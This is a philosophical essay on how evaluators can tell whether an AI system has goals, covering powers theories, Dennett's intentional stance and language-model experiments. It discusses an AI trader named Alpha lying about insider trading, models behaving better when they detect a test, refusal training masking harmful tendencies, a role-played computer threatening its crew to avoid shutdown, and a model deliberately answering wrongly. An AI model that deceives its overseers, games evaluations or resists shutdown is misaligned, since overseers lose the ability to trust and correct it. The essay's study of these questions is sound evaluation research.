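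Goal-directedness still comes in degrees on this account, since a power may withstand many disturbances or only a few, which raises the question of how many it must withstand to count as a goal. Braithwaite set a low threshold, requiring only that a system could reach the outcome in more than one set of conditions, and Nagel suggested that there might be no sharp line. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is willing to call all powers goal-directed. Tugby leans towards a low threshold but excludes a marble rolling across the floor, because it will not return to its course after a push. But a marble in a bowl does return to the bottom, so the old equilibrium problem remains, and an evaluator still has to ask how wide a range of obstacles a system can overcome.

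Some philosophers, including Bird in earlier work, doubt that large and complicated things have powers beyond those of the particles that compose them. Tugby replies that we are justified in accepting a higher-level property if it explains something. For example, nobody could learn what the thymus gland is for from a list of the movements of its electrons. An AI system's goals would have to meet the same standard, by explaining patterns in its behaviour that nobody could see in a list of its calculations.

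### What makes a power point at its effect

Salt that never touches water is still soluble. The philosopher David Armstrong thought this was a serious puzzle for powers theorists, because the salt then seems to point to something that doesn't exist.

George Molnar proposed in 2003 that powers are directed at their effects in the way that thoughts are directed at their objects. Someone can think about a unicorn although none exist, and a glass can be disposed to break although it never does. Philosophers call the directedness of thoughts intentionality, and many regard it as the mark of the mental. On Molnar's view, even electrons have a physical kind of intentionality. He built on earlier work, including Place (1996), which discussed the claim that the usual tests for intentionality fail to distinguish mental states from physical dispositions. Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*,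 objected that talk of physical intentionality suggests panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. He thought a functionalist account, which identifies a state by its causal role, would have the same advantages without suggesting panpsychism.

The parallel between powers and thoughts is also imperfect. A person can believe that George Orwell wrote *1984* without believing that Eric Blair did, although they were the same man, but anything that dissolves in water dissolves in H₂O. Thoughts can also leave out details, as when someone thinks of a glass as being somewhere on the bar but nowhere in particular. Molnar saw a similar vagueness in chancy powers, such as an electron's disposition to land somewhere on a screen. But the electron will land in one definite place that nothing fixed in advance, whereas the thinker has ignored where the glass is. Most importantly, people can think about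 an outcome without tending to bring it about, and a theory of powers is supposed to explain such tendencies.

Bird's own account, published in 2007, treats directedness as a relation between properties. Fragility bears this relation to breaking, and solubility to dissolving. Bird represents the pattern as a graph in which properties are points and relations are lines. For a goal-directed power, a line would run from the power to the type of outcome that is its goal. This account removes much of Armstrong's puzzle, because solubility points to dissolving in general, not to a particular event that has not happened.

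Outcomes that have never happened are still a problem. Philosophers who follow Aristotle hold that a type exists only if it has at least one instance, so it seems they must deny that anything has a power for an unprecedented outcome. Tugby follows Plato and holds that types exist whether or not they have instances. Other powers theorists think the Aristotelian view is adequate, or appeal to unrealised possibilities. Anyone who fears that an AI system might aim at something nobody has ever done needs some answer to this problem, but none of these answers would change what an evaluator could observe.

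Kroll takes directedness to be basic. His central claim, slightly simplified, is:

> To be disposed to do *M* in circumstances *C* is to be in a state directed at the end of doing *M* in *C*.

He doesn't mean that a vase wants to break. He uses sentences about events in progress to show that something can be directed at an outcome without having a purpose. "Steve is driving to Boston" can be true even if the car breaks down halfway, because the drive was already directed at his reaching Boston. "The salt is dissolving" can likewise be true even if someone takes the salt out of the water, and nobody need have intended it to dissolve.

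Kroll denies that Steve's drive is directed at Boston simply because he would have arrived if nothing had interrupted him. In Kroll's counterexample, Mary, a very bad swimmer, believes that she must cross the Atlantic to save her soul. She enters the sea near Boston and drowns after an hour. She would have reached the other side if her swim had somehow continued without interruption, but Kroll thinks she was only trying to swim across the Atlantic and was not in fact doing so.

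Tugby develops Kroll's version, adding plasticity and persistence to pick out which ends are goals. Mary's case is awkward for this use of Kroll's theory, because crossing the ocean was certainly her goal, yet on Kroll's description no process directed at that end was under way. Something else about her must have made it her goal.

### Whether naming a power explains anything

Kroll claims that finks and masks are not counterexamples to his theory. He distinguishes a disposition's stimulus, such as a blow to a vase, from its activation. Once a disposition is active, its effect either follows immediately or would follow if the resulting process continued uninterrupted. An antidote taken after poison interrupts a process that has already begun to damage the person's organs. When someone drops a vase wrapped in bubble wrap, the stimulus occurs but the disposition never becomes active.

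McKitrick (2017), in *Indirect Directness*, asks what an activation is. If the only sign that the vase's disposition was not activated is that the vase didn't start to break, then Kroll's principle has no counterexamples only because he has ruled them out by definition. He also needs to explain why a blow sometimes activates the disposition and sometimes doesn't. McKitrick suspects that any explanation would appeal to normal or ideal conditions, which Kroll criticises other theories for doing. Her objection is less serious for the poison, because a doctor can find the damage before the patient takes the antidote. It is strongest when nothing visible happens, and those are the cases that matter for claims that an AI system has a hidden goal.

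People have long suspected that powers never explain anything. In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Kroll replies to people who dislike "occult powers" that a counterfactual analysis doesn't explain what dispositions are either, since it only gives the conditions under which things have them. That is fair, but it doesn't show that his own notion is any clearer, and Tugby reports the complaint that we understand basic directedness no better than we understand dispositions.

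Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, give a more practical defence of attributing dispositions. People who know how much weight a lift can bear, or how likely a dog is to attack, can adjust their own behaviour. Attributing a disposition to a thing also indicates that some underlying structure in it causes the behaviour, which shows researchers where to look. Even the explanation given by Molière's doctor is informative, because it attributes the sleep to the opium and not to the warm bed.

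A goal claim explains a system's behaviour only if it adds something to the description of that behaviour. Saying that a chatbot flatters users because it has a power to flatter them just repeats the observation. Saying that it is directed at prolonging the conversation explains more, because this connects the flattery with two other habits, playing down bad news and ending replies with questions. It also predicts further habits. For instance, the chatbot might discourage users from logging off, and if it doesn't, the explanation loses support.

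### Goals that no power could reach

Tugby acknowledges that his theory may not cover every goal. In Ehring's example, a man called Smith tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith has a goal, but it is hard to believe that he has a power to do something physically impossible. One option is to treat deliberate action as having its own kind of goal-directedness, which depends on what the agent intends and needs no matching power. Tugby regards the resulting lack of unity as a disadvantage.

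The other option is to accept powers for effects that could never occur in our world. A car might have a power to move a certain way on a frictionless surface, although no such surfaces exist. Since Tugby thinks types can exist without instances, he can say that Smith's behaviour is directed at the type "travelling faster than light". He doubts that this will work for logical impossibilities, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture.

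An AI agent could easily be in that last position. Suppose someone asks it to prove a conjecture, and it tries one approach after another for hours before anyone discovers that the conjecture is false. A powers theorist could say the agent's power is for something possible, such as proving statements that have proofs. But then the power is not directed at what we would naturally call the agent's goal, which was to prove this conjecture.

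Mary's swim is a more ordinary case of the problem, because her goal was merely far beyond her strength. If having a goal required the ability to achieve it, a weak system would have few goals and would gain more as it grew stronger. The theory is more plausible if the relevant power is a tendency to work towards an outcome, which a system may have without the skill to succeed.

### Two thermostats with the same powers

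Bird's review gives a different kind of counterexample, involving two thermostats of the same design. On the first, the printed numbers have slipped around the dial without the user noticing, so when the pointer is at 20, the thermostat heats the room to 18 degrees. The second has correctly aligned numbers, and its user sets it to 18. Both heat their rooms to 18 degrees, and they would behave alike in any other circumstances. But the first is failing to achieve its goal of 20 degrees, while the second is achieving its goal. If Bird is right, two things can have exactly the same powers and different goals.

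Bird thinks the difference comes from the people who make and use the thermostats. He imagines an identical object that came into existence by accident, and suggests that it would not be a thermostat unless someone found it and used it as one. System-property theorists would disagree, and so would Tugby, who holds that a goal can be intrinsic to the system that has it. They can reply that the user of the faulty thermostat wants 20 degrees, but the device is directed at 18.

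This reply is convincing if we want to predict what a device will do. When a developer trains a model to be helpful and it learns to please people instead, we can use the developer's intention to recognise that something has gone wrong, but not to predict the model's behaviour. Evaluators need to know both the intended goal and the goal the model has acquired, and using the same word for both makes them easy to confuse.

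Bird is more puzzled by how a representation of a goal can direct what something does. As he writes his review, he represents what he is doing, whereas a heart presumably does not represent pumping blood. A powers theorist can count both activities as directed, but a system that represents its goal may be able to plan for it in ways a heart cannot.

### Dispositions of artificial systems

In their work on the dispositions of artificial systems, the philosophers Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish a disposition's strength from its robustness. A disposition is strong if it is very likely to show in the conditions that normally bring it out, and robust if it shows in a wide range of conditions. A dog that always sits at its owner's command but ignores everyone else's has a strong but not robust disposition to sit. How strong or robust a disposition must be before we attribute it to something depends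 on our purposes. If a dog occasionally attacks people, we may call it aggressive as a precaution, even though the chance of an attack is low.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply these ideas to two kinds of AI. Rule-based programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote. An early example was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own words. Kasirzadeh and McGeer compare the dispositions of such programs to the fragility of glass, because they don't change in response to experience. If an opponent keeps using a strategy that beats a rule-based chess program, the program will keep losing. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives, so its dispositions are more like the abilities that people and animals acquire through practice.

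These learned abilities differ from human ones in two ways that matter for goals. They don't fade when the system stops practising, and they can be strong without being robust. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that a simple learning system may perform almost perfectly in conditions like those of its training, then fail when they change slightly, often in ways that would not trouble a person. It can be hard to tell which features of the training data the system has learned. More advanced systems adapt better but still struggle in situations very different from their training. Evaluators therefore have reason not to treat a high success rate as proof of a goal. For example, an agent that reaches the coin on every training level may be strongly disposed to do so there but have no robust disposition to seek coins.

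Kasirzadeh and McGeer mention text generation only in passing, and Tugby and Kroll built their theories around examples such as thermostats and vases. Applying these accounts to language models goes beyond what the philosophers claim. On Kasirzadeh and McGeer's classification, a language model seems to be a mixed case. It acquires its dispositions through feedback in training, but its weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, much like the structure of a glass. It can still adapt to what the user says within a conversation.

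### Finks, masks and mimics in language models

The three kinds of interference that troubled counterfactual analyses all have plausible counterparts in language models.

A fink adds or removes a disposition at the moment of testing, so its counterpart in AI evaluation is a test that changes the model's state. An ordinary question doesn't change the model's weights, but some tests do. An evaluator may briefly train a model on examples of a harmful behaviour to find out whether it is concealing a tendency towards that behaviour. If the behaviour then appears, the training may have uncovered the tendency or created it, just as an electro-fink can make a dead wire live. Tugby's distinction between immediate and iterated powers helps separate having a goal from being able to acquire one. Developers could probably train most models to pursue some harmful goal, but that only shows that the models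 could acquire the goal, as the kind doctor could become a murderer.

A test can also change an agent that keeps notes between sessions. If an evaluator asks such an agent whether it tries to prolong conversations, the agent may write down that users dislike this and then keep its replies short. The question would then have removed the tendency it was meant to detect. Lewis's repair is easier to apply to software than to a cat, because an evaluator can save the weights and notes and run each test on a fresh copy.

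Copying cannot remove the influence of the question, which becomes part of the prompt. If a model works out from the wording that someone is testing it and behaves better, the wording could count as either a mask or a fink. It is a mask if the goal depends only on the weights, because the goal is still there but doesn't show in the model's behaviour. If the goal depends on the weights and the prompt together, the wording may be a fink, because it may have removed the goal.

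The counterpart of a mask is trained refusal, in which a developer trains a model to decline certain requests, hiding a tendency without removing it. Kroll's example of a computer processor shows how this could happen. The processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding tasks at once, which is why the computer has fans and a heatsink. Anyone able to build such a processor would know that it needed cooling, so it would overheat in hardly any possible case. Manley and Wasserman's analysis therefore implies that it isn't disposed to overheat. Kroll thinks this confuses the processor, which is disposed to overheat, with the computer, which isn't.

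A separate filter that blocks a model's harmful replies is very like the fans. The model still produces the replies, and anyone who switches off the filter will see them. Trained refusal is less clear, because training changes the model's own weights. It may leave the old tendency in place and add something that holds it back, which would be a mask inside the system, like the internal interference that Tugby allows in his bird of prey. It may instead weaken or replace the tendency. A model that refuses every harmful request would behave the same in either case. If a slight rewording of the request brings the behaviour back, that is some evidence of a mask, and studying the model's internal states may provide more.

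A model's written reasoning sometimes bears on McKitrick's question about activation. A model that begins to plan a harmful act and then declines resembles the patient who takes an antidote, because there are signs that a process started and something interrupted it. If the model declines at once, its behaviour fits both the fragile vase in bubble wrap and a vase that was never fragile. We know that Kroll's processor is disposed to overheat because we can remove the fans and watch. Someone who says that a model has a masked goal should likewise be able to say what masks it and what the model would do without the mask.

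Role-play can act as a mimic, producing output that suggests a goal the model lacks. Suppose a user asks a model to play a ship's computer that will do anything to avoid being switched off. The model writes threats and plans its escape, as a machine that wanted to survive might. But the user's request explains the threats, much as the man who hates the noise explains why the styrofoam dish would break. If the user asks instead for a computer that longs to be switched off, the model will probably play that part equally well, because its robust disposition is to stay in character.

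A mimic can still do damage: the man really would tear up the dish, and a model with access to real controls could lock the crew out while playing its part. An evaluator who wants to prevent harm therefore has to take the behaviour seriously even if only the character has the goal. People could also disagree about what has the goal. The model without the prompt may not have survival as a goal, but the model together with the prompt pursues it by different routes and despite obstacles, which is all that Tugby's criteria require.

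## Choosing which system the goal belongs to

Before testing whether a model has a goal, an evaluator has to decide what the goal would belong to. One candidate is the trained network, whose weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Another is the assistant, the character a commercial chatbot usually presents to users, often under a name such as Claude. The goal could also belong to the prompted system, the network together with a particular prompt and set of tools.

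### What the same lie can show

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a scenario that several research groups have used to study deception. The prompt tells the model it is a trading bot called Alpha and includes past messages from colleagues at its firm. Alpha then receives a tip, which company policy forbids it to trade on. If it makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Suppose Alpha says no.

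Something here seems to be trying to avoid blame. An evaluator needs to know which system that is to know what to expect when the prompt changes.

| What has the goal of avoiding blame | Same prompt, different tip | Coding job without Alpha, in which the model broke a rule | Unfinished news report about an AI system's misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Lies | Lies | Plays down the misconduct |
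| The assistant | Lies | Lies | Continues it like any other report |
| The prompted system | Lies | Owns up | Continues it like any other report |

If only the tip changes, every attribution predicts another lie, so an evaluator could run a hundred versions of the Alpha scenario without learning which system has the goal. The coding job and the news report are more informative. But some goals are harder to attribute to the right system than this one. A network that always aimed to please whoever wrote its prompt might lie as Alpha, because a lie seems to be wanted there, and then own up in the coding job. Its behaviour would match the bottom row of the table even though the goal belonged to the network.

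### The role-play view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that the network has any goals. They consider a network trained only to predict human writing. A developer can turn it into a chatbot by putting a short script, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, before the user's first message. The network then produces text that is likely to come next, which is roughly what such an assistant would say. As the conversation goes on, it can affect the network's output more than the script does. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for others. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the rejected lover and the rogue AI are both familiar characters in the stories networks learn from.

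"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot to an improvising performer, because the chatbot does not settle on a single character in advance. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object typically doesn't pick one, and just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers.

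An evaluator could run a similar check on motives by asking Alpha why it lied and regenerating the reply many times. If Alpha sometimes cites loyalty to the firm and sometimes fear of being switched off, the transcript probably had not determined either motive. The check is less informative if Alpha wrote private notes before it traded, because a chatbot could, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge, commit itself to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act.

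On the role-play view, a user who tricks a chatbot into being abusive has not exposed its true nature, because a different trick would bring out a different character. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) notes that this framing lets people use human terms for chatbots "with a degree of impunity". The characters can still do harm, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character that acts for itself begins to look "a little moot".

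### How later training selects a character

The 2023 argument concerns networks that have learned only to predict text. Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers reward the replies they prefer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network learns to simulate many characters from human writing, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, rather than giving the network goals of its own. They think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. For example, if we know that the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, we can predict that it will object to retraining that would make it answer them.

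In one of their examples, they wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which said that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal of, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, but it is common in stories about dangerous AI. An evaluator who read only the model's part of the transcript might think the Assistant had confessed. More likely, the opening words implied an AI with a secret goal, and the network filled in a common one from fiction.

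Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. Some people picture the network as an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Others think of it as more like an operating system, which runs the character but wants nothing itself. An intermediate possibility matters for the chatbot that tries to prolong conversations. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch to a different character whenever a user loses interest. The goal would then show up only in the pattern of switching. An evaluator who studied the characters one at a time would miss it, because none of them would need to want a longer conversation.

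Their evidence on this question is mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a data file and filled in the rest. A network with strong aims of its own would presumably show some sign of them when the Assistant is absent, but in this test the network behaved like a plain text predictor.

Another test gave a different result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message in which a user is about to flip a coin, so it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. If the coin lands heads, the model will get a dice problem, a kind of task it prefers, and if it lands tails, the model will have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. The effect appeared across many variants of the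 test, but not in the same network before post-training. Either the preference now belongs to more than the Assistant, or the network was writing the user's lines to suit the Assistant. The result counts against assuming that a character's goals affect only the character's own words.

The authors give two reasons to expect most goals to belong to characters. Post-training may mainly draw out what the network has already learned, and reusing a character is an easy way for a network to earn the rewards. Neither reason is guaranteed to keep holding. Systems that learned chess and Go without human examples became skilled at pursuing a goal, and they had no characters to reuse. Longer post-training could therefore produce goals that belong to no character. However, the authors did not find that their model predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

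### One agent per conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's dispositions to act are stable enough for it to have desires. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

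However, a change in behaviour is a problem only when it happens for reasons unconnected with any plausible goal. They cite experiments in which chatbots played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier ChatGPT model made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. A person might do the same after learning what it is like to receive an offer, so the change could be a sensible response to experience.

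Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend the claim that chatbots have desires. The first is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. Wanting to win then explains a chatbot's chess moves on Tuesday, even though it has no interest in the poetry it wrote on Monday. The second is to look for a stable goal behind the changes, such as pleasing the user. On that hypothesis, a model that contradicts itself may be telling different users what they want to hear. This explanation could be made to fit any inconsistency, so anyone who offers it should say beforehand what would please each user. If the model's answers change with the font or the order of the questions, and not with what users want, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

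They also raise doubts about models that work as agents with tools. Such an agent usually takes its goal from a user's instructions, starts each session without memories, and acts under the combined influence of its training and its prompts, which may conflict. The objection that the goal comes from the user is the weakest, at least for a behavioural theorist. An employee who adopts an employer's aim still has that aim, and the system-property theorists had good reasons to ignore where goals come from. Conflicting influences are a more serious problem, because an agent that follows whichever is strongest at the moment may have no goal that explains the whole session.

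Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who wrote in 2025 about what ChatGPT wants, prefer to treat each conversation as a separate agent. Goldstein summarised their view, "objective interpretationism", in a comment on pauldfr's blog. He says that desires exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, and that such desires are as real as the plates. He suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of desires that belongs to the whole model. On this view, if an agent's desires explain what it does in one conversation, it doesn't matter that the same network has other desires elsewhere.

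The blogger replied that geologists infer the existence of plates because plates cause earthquakes and mountains. The same inference is less clearly justified for desires if we don't say what inside the model causes the behaviour. Goldstein's view doesn't require structured internal representations, so he needs some other account of how a desire explains behaviour.

David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether the desires are real. He identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not with the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks this search for a physical location is futile. For an evaluator, that criticism is fair when applied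 to hardware, since moving a conversation to an identical machine should not change what the model does. But the choice between network and conversation does affect predictions, as the table shows.

Treating each conversation as a separate agent makes safety testing harder. A thousand test conversations then test a thousand different agents, none of which will take part in the model's later work. To predict the next agent's goals, an evaluator has to rely on something the agents share, such as their weights or standing instructions. This means making claims about the network again, this time about which kinds of agent it tends to produce.

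### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

The strongest case for attributing goals to prompted systems comes from agents with their own records. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents all relied on the same kind of language model. Each resident had its own text file containing its backstory, memories and plans. One resident's file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the others and asked what activities they would like. Its conversations over the day seem to have little in common unless we attribute that goal to it. The goal can't belong to the network, since the same network was also running neighbours who had other plans. If someone swapped two residents' files, we would expect the goals to move with the files.

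How many systems have goals under interpretationism depends on whether the view is pure or supplemented, a distinction that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from the philosopher William Child. Under pure interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can suitably interpret it as having them. Supplemented interpretationism also requires some further background conditions to hold. One reason to add them is that some pure versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett avoids this by requiring that beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

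On a pure version, the network, the assistant and Alpha could all have goals at the same time, as long as an observer could interpret each of them that way. Dennett's condition is more selective. If the prompt tells Alpha to protect itself at any cost, its instructions may explain the lie as well as any desire does. If Alpha invents a cover story that nobody suggested, and changes it when the boss checks the records, the desire starts to explain more than the instructions do. A theorist could add other conditions, such as a memory that outlasts the conversation, which would exclude most chatbots but include the residents of Smallville. An evaluator who leaves these conditions unstated can count or dismiss almost any transcript as evidence of a goal.

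### When the beliefs are uncertain too

All of these attributions assume that Alpha believes it is trading shares. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us predict the third. We usually know two of the three for an animal, but often only the action for a language model. If Alpha believes the firm is real and wants to avoid blame, it will lie to its boss. If it believes the prompt is a fiction exercise and wants to write what the story calls for, it will produce the same words without trying to deceive anyone.

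The paper's experiments suggest that prompts affect beliefs as well as desires. In one, the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They then tried prompts from a set of honesty tests, such as one that casts the model as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President. With these, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Instructing Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen also lacked the lasting effect of telling it that it was Qwen. The researchers conclude that the plain statement may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case Gemini was not lying when it said that it was Qwen.

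Most of the models in the study, when asked, rated the honesty tests as much less plausible than prompts from real users. But asking a model whether a scenario is realistic is only a partial solution, because the question may itself make the model suspect that it isn't. Details that a model adds unprompted can be better evidence. For example, Gemini described the secret agent's posture and gaze between his lines of dialogue, as someone writing a story would.

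A wrong answer can also have an innocent explanation. The researchers gave Gemma, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon. They also told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then added that it had done so deliberately to frustrate the user. A model with the goal of deceiving the user would not have disclosed this, unless it lacked the self-control to withhold it. The researchers think Gemma was more probably compromising between refusing and following the format instruction.

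The authors suggest studying agents that can edit files or run programs, because their actions can contradict what they say. This helps, but the trade in the Alpha scenario is also an action, and an evaluator can't tell from it whether Alpha believes the market is real or fictional. The evaluator would need an action that makes sense under only one of these beliefs. For instance, if neither the instructions nor the story mentioned the logs, an agent that believed the scenario was fictional would have no reason to delete them.

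### What can keep a goal when the prompt changes

For a powers theorist, a goal has to belong to something that can keep it even when it isn't showing in behaviour. The network is the obvious choice because its weights stay the same when the prompt changes, but it can produce a scrupulous trader as easily as a dishonest one. In Tugby's terms, the network seems to have only iterated powers to pursue either trader's goals, since it must first receive the right prompt. The goals it has immediately would be those that persist across prompts, perhaps staying in character or pleasing the user.

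Alpha's goal fits better with the prompted system, which has an immediate power to hide the trade even if nobody ever asks about it. Because every message adds to the prompt, the theorist must then say how much of the prompt can change before the system becomes a different one. The assistant is the most awkward bearer of the goal because, like a character in a script, it has no internal states apart from those of the network that produces it, and so has no causal base of its own. A powers theorist can instead attribute to the network a standing tendency to act as the assistant would. If Marks and colleagues are right, post-training has built this tendency into the weights.

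An interpreter is freer to choose whichever level predicts best. Knowing Alpha's role may be enough to predict its next message. But a developer deciding whether to release the network needs to know what it will do under prompts that nobody has written yet, and Alpha's motives are a poor guide to that. The danger is that an interpreter can change levels after a prediction fails, blaming the character when the model lies and crediting the network when it is honest. A few reruns could refute the claim that Alpha will hide the trade from anyone who asks while this prompt is in place. But nobody can test the claim that "the model" is deceptive until someone specifies whether the model includes the prompt.

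## Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

After choosing a system, an evaluator needs a way to compare the goals the system might have. Interpretationists compare them by how well each one predicts its behaviour. Daniel Dennett developed this idea for people, animals and machines, and computer scientists have since turned it into formulas that score each candidate goal.

### The intentional stance

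Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting what an object will do. You decide to treat the object as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

By default, you assume the object believes the truths that matter to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. You assume a person has basic desires for things like survival, food and comfort, and also wants whatever seems a good means to them. You start by assuming the object is perfectly rational and lower that standard when it falls short. If you attribute a false belief or a self-destructive desire, you need a special explanation of how it arose.

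Dennett contrasts this with two other strategies. From the physical stance, you predict what a thing will do using its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as its designer meant it to. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but you need the physical stance to predict what the clock will do if someone fills it with liquid helium.

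Someone could take any of these stances towards a language model that is repairing a program. They could try to trace the signals through the chips, though nobody could do this by hand. They could rely on the specification and predict that the model will stop when it reaches its output limit. Or they could predict that it will run the tests again after its next edit, because it wants the tests to pass and doesn't yet know whether they do.

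The intentional stance can be made to fit even the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. We could treat the lectern as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett excludes it because the stance gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. The stance does help us predict what a chess computer will do. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have anything to recommend them, so by assuming that the computer wants to win we can rule out most of the others.

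### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

If a system has a goal whenever attributing one helps us predict its behaviour, then whether it has the goal may seem to depend on how clever we are. Dennett discusses an objection from Robert Nozick about Martians who know enough physics to predict everything on Wall Street without attributing desires to anyone. Dennett replies that Martians who tracked only particles would not see what the different ways of placing the same order have in common. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have placed that order with countless other finger movements and sounds, and the effect on the market would have been the same.

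Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes the stance to mean, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is goal-directed. Dennett admitted that he had sometimes invited such readings and said he wanted to discourage them.

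Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the point more precise with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Transmitting such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If most of the dots form five black squares, a shorter description is "ten black, then ten white, and so on", plus a list of the exceptions. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. Attributing a goal can shorten a description in the same way, as when "it is trying to win" replaces a long list of chess moves, with the blunders listed as exceptions.

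Powers theorists want more than this, although Dennett says that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a crowd more reliably in New York than in Tokyo. He defines a causal power as a difference in the world that makes a further difference, one that experimenters can test by changing the conditions. If no experiment could ever reveal a model's goal, the model would have no causal power in this sense, but on Tugby's account it could still have the goal.

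### How the stance differs from a reduction

For Dennett, a system has a desire if the desire belongs to the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour as a whole. An interpretation can be the best one despite some failures, and he doesn't tie a goal to a single counterfactual about success. His procedure depends on the idea of a rational agent and on judgements about what it ought to want. Unlike the system-property theorists, who wanted to replace claims about goals with descriptions of movements, he doesn't try to define these in purely physical terms.

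Scoring goals by prediction helps to show that Scheffler's cat wants a mouse rather than cream, because an interpreter also attributes beliefs. Given its experience of mouseholes, the cat ought to believe that mice come out of them and that cream does not, so only the desire for a mouse predicts that it will crouch beside a mousehole. The cat can have this desire even if the hole is empty. But the interpreter also has to get the beliefs right, which is harder with a language model.

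The intentional stance is still a behavioural account. If two models would act alike in every possible situation, their behaviour gives an interpreter no reason to assign them different goals, even if they work differently inside.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, some rule takes it directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, its outputs tend to maximise some utility function. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals, and gives an overall probability to the behaviour that the observer has recorded. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' theorem gives:

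> P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Here *G* is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and *D* is its probability if the system is a device. A short description generally has a higher starting probability than a long one. A device description of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves would need a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A falling stone is simpler to describe as a device, because even if we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola. Orseau and colleagues agree with Dennett that a thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

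One test of the method uses a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it heads for one of the balloons, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to each of five paths, so a lower number means a better fit.

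| Path of the triangle | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The simple rule "if there is a wall in front, turn right" accounts for the wall-following path without any goal, though an onlooker might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. A weakness of the method is that it only compares two hypotheses. For the random path, it gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, even though neither hypothesis explains the path well.

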